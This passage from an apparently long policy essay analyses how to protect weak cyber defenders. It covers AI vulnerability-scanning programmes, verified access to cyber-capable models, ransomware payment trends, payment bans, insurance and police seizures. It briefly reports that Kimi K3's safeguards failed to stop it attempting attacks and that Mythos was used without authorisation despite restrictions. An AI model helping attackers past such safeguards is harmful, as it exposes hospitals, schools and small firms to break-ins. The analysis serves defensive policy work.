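Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified flaws from April to July, and Anthropic expects the real number to be at least five times higher because it surveyed only some partners. But outsiders can't count how many flaws the partners have repaired in their own products.

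### From reports to repairs

The public record is better for open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. The figures below, from Anthropic's public dashboard, are for 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

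Anthropic had reported flaws to 680 projects, and maintainers had patched about one in eight of those flaws. The share was similar in spring. According to Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported by then, and some had asked the company to slow down.

Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details. Some secrecy is unavoidable while a flaw has no patch, and in May many maintainers had received the reports only a few weeks earlier. That was a weaker excuse by November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the results a failure and counts only 217 repairs, 15 of them since early September.

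Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that 217 is the number of flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public list, while 629 includes every flaw that maintainers have patched, whether or not they answered the report. The larger number is the better measure of safety, but even by that count, seven in eight reported flaws have no known patch. Many of those were reported recently, because Anthropic sent a large batch of reports in the autumn.

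VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. Most of the flaws may have been of little use to criminals, or patches may have arrived before criminals took an interest. VulnCheck sells data about flaws, so it has a commercial reason to stress which ones attackers use.

The quality of the reports matters as much as their number. Outside firms judged 94.2% of the reported flaws they checked to be real, but they checked only about 17% of the total, and that figure of 94.2% includes duplicates and problems that maintainers chose not to fix. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic as not being security flaws, rated six as minor, and had yet to assess nine.

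More checking before a report goes out seems to help. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which Microsoft and GitHub, the main website where programmers share code, reduced thousands of AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Cornelißen's small effort, which checks every finding and sends a demonstration with it, reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and 80% of the flaws were repaired. These projects may have been easier to work with than the 680 on Anthropic's list, but the difference is large.

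Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service that began in October, sends unreviewed bug reports to open-source projects that ask for them (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). Skipping review is faster, and a foundation with paid staff may prefer it. But when a project has a single volunteer, the person with the least time has to do the checking instead of Anthropic. Anthropic also offers proposed patches and has set aside $35 million in credits for groups that help maintainers. When it announced the scanner, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the work so far had not reduced the risk enough.

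### Wider access to strong models

OpenAI chose to give more people access and verify their identities. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, announced in February 2026, automates identity checks so that defenders run into fewer refusals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that in April OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. In a policy paper, OpenAI argues against both unrestricted release and confining the strongest models to a few organisations.

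Wider access to AI models for security work reaches more small security firms and independent researchers, but it gives criminals more chances to pass the checks with a stolen identity. It does little for organisations with no security staff. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* also offers $10 million in credits to teams with a proven record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software or critical infrastructure, but few weak defenders have such a record.

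In June 2026 Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos. Its safeguards block most security work that could also help an attacker. Surnow reports that prominent researchers have complained that such safeguards make public models nearly useless to them. A shop owner will notice the safeguards less, because public models still review code, help to patch known flaws and sort security alerts.

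Access can also disappear. In June the US government required Anthropic to get licences before supplying its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost them without warning. A hospital that had replaced its IT contractor with an AI system would have been in serious trouble.

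Anthropic merged its access schemes in October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the terms in force in early December 2026. The lowest of the three tiers, Defense Access, is open to small organisations and individuals with a paid subscription, and covers work such as investigating break-ins and confirming suspected flaws. Volunteer maintainers must provide photo identification, and organisations must provide their registration details. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

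Applicants must already use two-factor login and replace their access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December they will have to use phishing-resistant two-factor login and give up long-lived keys. These conditions are sensible, since a thief who took over an approved account would get its privileges. But more than half of British businesses don't use even ordinary two-factor login, so the organisations with the weakest security would have to improve it before getting this help.

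### Scanning as a service

Most weak defenders, such as clinics, don't write software, so a tool that searches source code is of little use to them. They need someone to check their systems for unsafe settings, exposed machines and missing patches, and then fix the problems. Surnow's proposal that an AI company or a trusted third party scan small firms' systems fits this need better than giving those firms access to the model.

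Some AI developers already let security firms use their models to protect customers. Under Anthropic's terms, an approved firm can use the models on a customer's behalf if its own staff review the results and the customer never gives the model instructions. Even a small testing firm can qualify for the middle tier, which allows simulated attacks, if it has been in business for a year and has two certified testers. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that OpenAI lets security companies build its models into their products. OpenAI expanded that programme in August. Giving customers only the results also reduces misuse because, as Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) points out, someone who receives only a patch or an alert can't ask the model for an exploit.

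The customer still has to pay the security firm, and nobody has yet published how much these services cost a small organisation or how many break-ins they prevent. For a school with no technical staff, the contract also has to cover repairs. A firm with access to hundreds of clinics is itself an attractive target, as the ConnectWise break-in showed.

### Cost and effort

| Measure | Approximate cost per organisation | What the weak defender has to do |
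|---|---|---|
| Secure defaults | Little for each extra customer | Leave the setting on |
| Emailed warning | Almost nothing to send | Read it and make the repair |
| Quarantine | The internet provider's support calls | Clean the device |
| Cyber Essentials, micro business | £320 a year plus tax and improvements | Meet five controls and renew each year |
| MS-ISAC, with federal funding | $1,500 a year | Join and change a setting |
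| US school pilot | $94,000 a year | Apply, then buy and run the protection |
| Anthropic's local-government credits | Up to $100,000 | Apply and provide staff |
| Project Glasswing | Up to $500,000 in credits per partner | Install the resulting patches |

The Glasswing figure is the promised $100 million divided by about 200 partners. It is higher than the others, but it doesn't count the non-partners that the spending also protects. If a million small organisations installed the resulting patches, the spending would come to $100 for each.

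A low cost per organisation can also hide a low success rate. In the experiment with vulnerable websites, owners read and acted on only about one in 43 reports. If each report costs 10 cents to send, a repair costs $4.30, so email warnings are worth sending even though nearly all of them fail. A $94,000 grant has to prevent far more harm to be worthwhile, and neither the school pilot nor the state grants have yet produced a comparison of break-ins with and without the money.

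An organisation with no technical staff benefits mainly from measures that a product maker, cloud provider or shared service can carry out for it. One with a competent IT contractor can also make good use of warnings, a certificate and perhaps a strong AI model. Anyone who funds protection for weak defenders should therefore find out who will do the work before deciding what to buy.

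## Reducing what attackers earn

A village school that has nobody to install software updates would still be safer if breaking into it earned nothing. Governments, banks and AI companies can work towards that without asking the school to do anything. They have four options in the break-even model: lower the payoff from a break-in, raise the cost of cashing out, make arrest more likely, or make each attempt more expensive. But a measure that makes only some victims less profitable may shift attacks to the others.

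### How much victims pay

Most ransomware victims now refuse to pay. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found that a record low of 28% paid in 2025, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives Chainalysis's earlier figures as 78.9% for 2022, 72.2% for 2023 and 63.8% for 2024. Claimed attacks rose by half in 2025, so these rates imply about a third fewer payments than the year before.

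The fall in 2025 looks too steep to come only from victims' decisions. Counts of claimed attacks come from websites where gangs name their victims, and gangs have reasons to exaggerate. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a group called DeadLock posted a batch of what seem to be old cases in July 2026.

Criminals' total income from ransomware barely changed between 2024 and 2025. Chainalysis first counted $813 million in payments for 2024 and $820 million for 2025, a rise of about 1%. It has since revised the 2024 figure to $892 million, and it expects the 2025 figure to reach $900 million as it identifies more payments. *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* (Trent, 2026) describes an 8% drop because it compares the first count for 2025 with the revised count for 2024.

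Payment rates stayed low in 2026. Coveware negotiates with criminals on victims' behalf, and its *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that the payment rate among its clients hit a record low in the second quarter. *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026), also from Coveware, reports that the rate rose slightly in the third quarter, when nearly 80% of incidents ended without a payment. The median payment rose from $150,000 to $400,000 between the two quarters while the average fell from $1.9 million to $1.0 million, so a few large cases can change these figures greatly.

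Ransomware gangs listed 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026, the most on record. The research site Comparitech separately counted 2,627 attacks, with significant increases in education and healthcare, according to *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026).

Cheaper attacks could explain why attacks are rising while fewer victims pay. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) describes one security company's cases. In the third quarter of 2025, half of its 18 clients paid, at an average of $240,000. A year later, about six of 29 paid, at an average of $321,000. The criminals' average income per case fell from $120,000 to about $66,000. That fall would make these attacks unprofitable if each success cost the attacker $100,000, but they are still very profitable at $3,360, the earlier figure for AI attacks that succeed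 one time in 20.

At that cost, and ignoring the costs of laundering and negotiation, attacks on victims who pay $321,000 remain profitable until the share who pay falls to about 1%. For clinics that could pay no more than $20,000, the threshold is about 17%. A general fall in payment rates should therefore protect small organisations before large ones. Small organisations lose some of this advantage if they are easier to break into or more likely to pay. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) gives some reason to worry about this, because it describes cheap, high-volume attacks on mid-sized companies in which gangs demand less but more victims than average pay.

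### Paying for a key and paying for silence

A ransom can buy a key to unlock files, a promise not to publish stolen data, or both. Victims can test a key, but they can't check whether the criminals have deleted the stolen data. When police took over the LockBit gang's systems in February 2024, they found data that victims had paid the gang to delete.

Victims seem to have learned from such cases. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that about a quarter of victims paid in the CL0P gang's first mass data-theft campaign, in 2021. By the second quarter of 2026, only 15% of Coveware's clients paid when criminals stole data without locking anything.

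This helps a law firm with embarrassing files, but it could hurt hospitals. Coveware expects some gangs to return to simpler methods with more predictable results. If they go back to encrypting files, fewer patients will have their records stolen for blackmail, but more will find their hospital closed.

### The case for and against a ban

A victim that pays a ransom helps finance attacks on others but doesn't bear the losses from those attacks. *On the Economics of Ransomware* (2017) models organisations that choose how much to spend on backups and whether to pay, and finds a sizeable gap between what they choose separately and what would be best for all of them. Banning ransom payments is one way to close the gap. A ban could also benefit the organisations it covers, if criminals stop attacking victims who aren't allowed to pay.

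An organisation wants criminals to believe it will never pay, but once they have locked its files, paying may be its cheapest option. Economists call this a commitment problem. Suppose a hospital would lose £5 million if it rebuilt its systems without paying, and that paying a £1 million ransom would cut its other losses to £1 million. After an attack, paying saves it £3 million. If the yearly chance of an attack is 10%, the hospital's expected yearly loss is £200,000 when it can pay. If ransom payments were banned, that chance would have to fall below 4% for the hospital to be better off.

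That calculation leaves out patients, who would wait longer for treatment, and other organisations, which would benefit if the gang earned less. According to a report from the Wisconsin Legislature, attacks in 2019 forced Campbell County Health in Wyoming to cancel operations and DCH Health System in Alabama to stop admitting patients. DCH bought a decryption key from the attackers within days.

Refusing to pay can also be expensive when no lives are at stake. Baltimore refused a ransom demand of about $76,000 in 2019, and its budget office estimated the city's losses at $18.2 million, according to Ward and Smith's *The Extortion Economy*. Paying wouldn't have prevented all of those losses, since the city would still have had to check and rebuild systems that intruders had controlled.

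A government that bans ransom payments could allow exceptions for emergencies. Government Technology's *Banning Ransomware Payments Brings New Challenges* reports that the Biden administration considered a national ban with waivers. But if hospitals can get a waiver only when patients are in danger, criminals have a reason to endanger patients. A strict ban avoids this incentive only if criminals believe the government would let a hospital stay closed. Some victims might also pay in secret, which would deprive the police of information. A ban only on payments to stop criminals from releasing stolen data would be much easier to maintain, because those payments buy victims so little.

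### North Carolina and Florida

North Carolina banned ransom payments by state agencies and local governments, including public schools, in late 2021. The law also forbids them to communicate with the attackers and requires them to notify the state's technology department, which responds to the incident. The Record's *An inside look into states' efforts to ban gov't ransomware payments* quotes a state official who says the law takes the decision "off the table". Florida's ban on ransom payments by state agencies, counties and municipalities took effect in July 2022. These bodies must report ransomware incidents within 12 hours, according to Hunton's *Florida Enacts Law Prohibiting State Agencies from Paying Cyber Ransoms*.

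Nobody seems to have measured whether either law reduced attacks. In 2022 StateScoop quoted the ransomware analyst Brett Callow as doubting that a local ban on ransom payments by public bodies would work, and CPO Magazine found very few real cases to test the idea. Florida's law didn't stop every attack. In 2024 the RansomHub gang broke into the state's health department, which could not legally pay, and published the stolen data.

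A study could compare attacks on local governments in North Carolina with those in neighbouring states before and after the ban. It would need data from several states over several years, because one state may have only a handful of known cases a year. Researchers would also have to check whether attacks on private clinics and charities rose, because gangs might switch to those victims.

North Carolina's incident responders probably help a small county more than the state's ban on paying ransoms does. A county that is barred from paying and has no one to restore its files benefits from the ban only if attacks become rarer.

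### The British plan

Britain plans to go further by banning ransom payments from the whole public sector and from operators of critical national infrastructure, such as power stations. The government announced the plan on 3 December 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026), the ban will be part of a National Security Bill, so it is not yet law. Many central government departments already can't pay, and whether a wider ban would deter attackers is untested, as Mondaq's *UK government looks set to introduce ransomware payment ban and mandatory reporting* points out.

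Private companies outside critical infrastructure could still pay ransoms, but medium and large ones would have to report an attack within 72 hours and again after 28 days. According to *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026), the government's announcement left out an earlier plan to make victims tell officials before paying, so that officials could block illegal payments. Small firms won't have to report at all, so the new figures will cover them least, even though they are the victims officials already know least about.

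Experts doubt that banning payments by some sectors would change criminals' choice of victims, because many gangs attack whatever they can get into. An intruder who discovers that the victim is a school has already broken in and may steal its records anyway. The government also won't publish a full list of infrastructure operators. Martin asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell whether a victim is allowed to pay, and got no answer.

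Keeping secret which companies a ransom ban covers could also help those it doesn't cover, much as hidden car trackers help protect cars without them. Suppose that 30% of a group of similar companies would pay a ransom, and the ban covers a fifth of the group. If attackers can't tell which companies are covered, they can expect only 24% to pay, so the whole group becomes slightly less profitable to attack. Schools and hospitals are easy to recognise, so a ban on them is more likely to divert attacks to private dentists and small law firms. The government has promised £90 million to help small and medium-sized businesses use the NCSC's services, which could offset some of the diversion if firms without technical staff can use the help it pays for.

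### Insurers and ransoms

An insurer that covers ransoms has its own reasons to pay. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Ransomware Attacks Prompt Tough Question for Local Officials* (2020) describes a small city whose insurer negotiated a demand of about $750,000 down to $470,000 and advised the city to pay. The city's own share was $10,000, so refusing would have looked attractive only if rebuilding cost the city almost nothing.

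An insurer compares the ransom with the cost of recovery and mostly ignores the attacks that the ransom will finance. A company that insures a tenth of the market would bear about a tenth of those later losses, so it has slightly more reason than a single victim to refuse to pay. Insurers can also reduce ransom payments by requiring backups before they sell a policy.

*Ransomware Economics* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) examined 481 attacks in the Netherlands. Victims with restorable backups were about 27 times less likely to pay. Insured victims were no more likely to pay than uninsured ones, but those who did paid 2.8 times as much. Insured firms may differ from others in unobserved ways, but the result suggests that insurance raises the size of ransoms more than their number. Limits on insurance reimbursement could therefore reduce gangs' income, though a clinic without savings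 would lose part of its protection.

### Cashing out

The best evidence for disrupting criminals' payment systems comes from spam. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam messages over three months, traced them to the shops behind them, and made more than 100 test purchases of drugs, fake luxury goods and pirated software. Three banks handled the card payments for about 95% of the goods advertised. A seller could replace a blocked web address in hours for a few dollars, but finding another bank took much longer and cost far more.

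McCoy and colleagues tested the idea a year later in *Priceless*. Brand owners bought from the sellers to identify their banks, then complained to the card networks, and the banks closed the sellers' accounts. Sellers of pirated software suffered especially badly. The tactic worked because card networks could fine the banks and almost all buyers wanted to pay by card.

Ransomware gangs take payment in cryptocurrency, so there is no card network to complain to, but they depend on a few places to exchange it. Chainalysis found that 199 deposit addresses received 80% of the ransom money it traced in 2020. Governments have since imposed sanctions on exchanges that launder ransom money. The United States sanctioned the Russian exchange Garantex in 2022, and an international police operation seized its websites in March 2025, but a successor called Grinex appeared within weeks.

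Crowdfund Insider's *On-Chain Ransomware Payments Dip Slightly but Remain Relatively Stable* cites Chainalysis's view that sanctions and action against the hosting companies criminals use have raised the criminals' costs. Since total payments hardly moved, the higher costs may have reduced gangs' profits more than their attacks. Sanctions enforcement has also been slow. Britain has sanctioned 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals since 2024, which makes it illegal to pay them, but it opened its first investigation into a suspected breach of cyber sanctions only in 2026.

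Raising the cost of cashing out protects small victims more if the cost is a fixed amount per ransom than if it is a percentage. If laundering costs $10,000 per ransom, a clinic that would pay $8,000 is no longer worth attacking, while a company that would pay $1 million still is. If launderers instead take 20% of each ransom, attackers lose a fifth of their revenue from both. Gangs can also reduce the effect of a fixed cost by laundering many small ransoms together.

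### Seizures and arrests

Researchers have measured the effects of police action most carefully in the market for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working. "Booter" services sell these attacks for a few tens of dollars a month, and schools are among the victims. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared five years of attack records with the dates of arrests, court cases and seizures. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) studied a later series of seizures.

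| Action | Measured fall in attacks | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Closure of a large forum's booter market, 2016 | Significant | 13 weeks |
| FBI seizures and arrests, December 2018 | About a third | At least 10 weeks |
| International seizures, December 2022 | 20–40% | About 6 weeks at most |
| International seizures, May 2023 | Little or none | – |

Over half of the sites that police seized in December 2022 returned, typically within a day. The replacements attracted 80% to 90% fewer visitors, and some operators left the business, but other services absorbed the demand. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues, 2019) found no significant reduction in the traffic that reached victims after the 2018 seizures. The two studies of those seizures measured attacks differently, so the effect is less certain than the table suggests.

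Cheap advertisements may have worked better than some seizures. From late 2017, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning young people that booters are illegal. British attacks stopped growing for about six months while American attacks kept rising, according to Collier and colleagues. A teenager who sees such a warning can easily stop, but a professional gang has less reason to if it is in a country that won't arrest its members.

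Police action against ransomware gangs has had mixed results. The operation against LockBit seems to have damaged that gang for good. LockBit relaunched, but it posted fewer victims in each successive quarter of 2026 and dropped out of the ten most active groups. Pogorelec cites researchers who think the criminals who carried out its attacks had found other partners and declined to come back. Most people who work for a gang can join another after police ruin its name. In the third quarter, 117 groups claimed victims, up from 91 in the second, and the ten largest accounted for 49% of victims, down from 71% in the first.

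The effect on ransom payments may have lasted longer. Chainalysis's total fell from about $1.25 billion in 2023 to $892 million in 2024, the year of the LockBit operation, and has not recovered. The police operation explains only part of that fall, because another large gang, BlackCat, also collapsed in 2024 after cheating its partners, and victims were becoming less willing to pay.

Police can also help victims directly. In 2022 the FBI secretly entered the Hive gang's systems and gave more than 300 victims their decryption keys. It estimated that this saved them $130 million in ransoms. A small organisation gains as much from a free key as a large one does, and perhaps more if it has no backups.

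But a badly timed operation can make weak defenders worse off. The BlackCat gang's own rules had partly protected hospitals. After the FBI disrupted the gang in December 2023 without shutting it down, its leader encouraged its partners to attack hospitals. American agencies reported that healthcare then became the most common target among the nearly 70 victims the gang named over the next two months.

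### Restricting models and closing accounts

AI companies can make attacks more expensive by limiting who gets their strongest models, checking customers' identities and banning abusive accounts. How much more expensive depends on the attacker's next-best option. Suppose a break-in costs $168 with a closed model, while a downloadable model costs $50 an attempt and succeeds once in ten attempts, so each break-in costs $500 on average. Blocking the closed model completely would add $332 to the cost of a break-in, which would not deter an attacker from targeting a hospital that might pay $300,000.

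Restricting the strongest models matters much more when the models attackers could use instead can't do the job at all. Kimi K3, for example, could not write the most serious browser exploits. Such restrictions therefore give more direct protection to organisations that patch promptly than to those with old flaws or weak passwords, which cheap models can already exploit.

The National Academies accept that controlled access, export controls on AI hardware and limits on distributing models may slow the spread of attack tools, but judge these measures "unlikely to be durable". Events in 2026 support that judgement. Surnow mentions reports of unauthorised use of Mythos despite its tight restrictions, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

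Size may slow the spread of the strongest open models a little. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model, so storing it at one byte per parameter takes 2.8 terabytes of memory. Few criminals own machines with that much memory, so most would have to rent them or buy access from a company that runs the model. Those companies could check their customers, as banks do. But ARTEX users mostly chose small, cheap models, which are easier to run privately and are available from many suppliers.

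Removing attack software has been even less effective. Between 1,500 and 2,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had bookmarked ARTEX within ten weeks of its release, according to the FBI warning that Salina Post reprinted. Anyone who wanted the software could have copied it before the developer took it down. Researchers made their count of exposed control panels about a month after the removal. Without an earlier count, nobody can tell whether the removal slowed adoption, but it clearly didn't stop existing users.

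Banning accounts raises attackers' costs significantly only if it happens quickly. If a replacement account costs $50 and each account lasts for 100 attempts, bans add 50 cents to the cost of each attempt. If the company closes each account during its first attempt, bans add $50 and also interrupt the attack. Monitoring may also let the company see who the targets are, which isn't possible with open-weight models. After the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, Anthropic closed the accounts involved and notified affected organisations. Such warnings are most useful to organisations that have no monitoring of their own.

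Restricting models mainly gives defenders time, and the value of that time depends on how they use it. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, as AISI estimates, the members of Project Glasswing would have a few months to find and repair flaws before criminals can search for them with comparable models. That is long enough for a clinic that takes 40 days to install a patch, provided the patch comes out early in the period, but it doesn't help a hospital whose scanner stopped receiving patches from its maker years ago.
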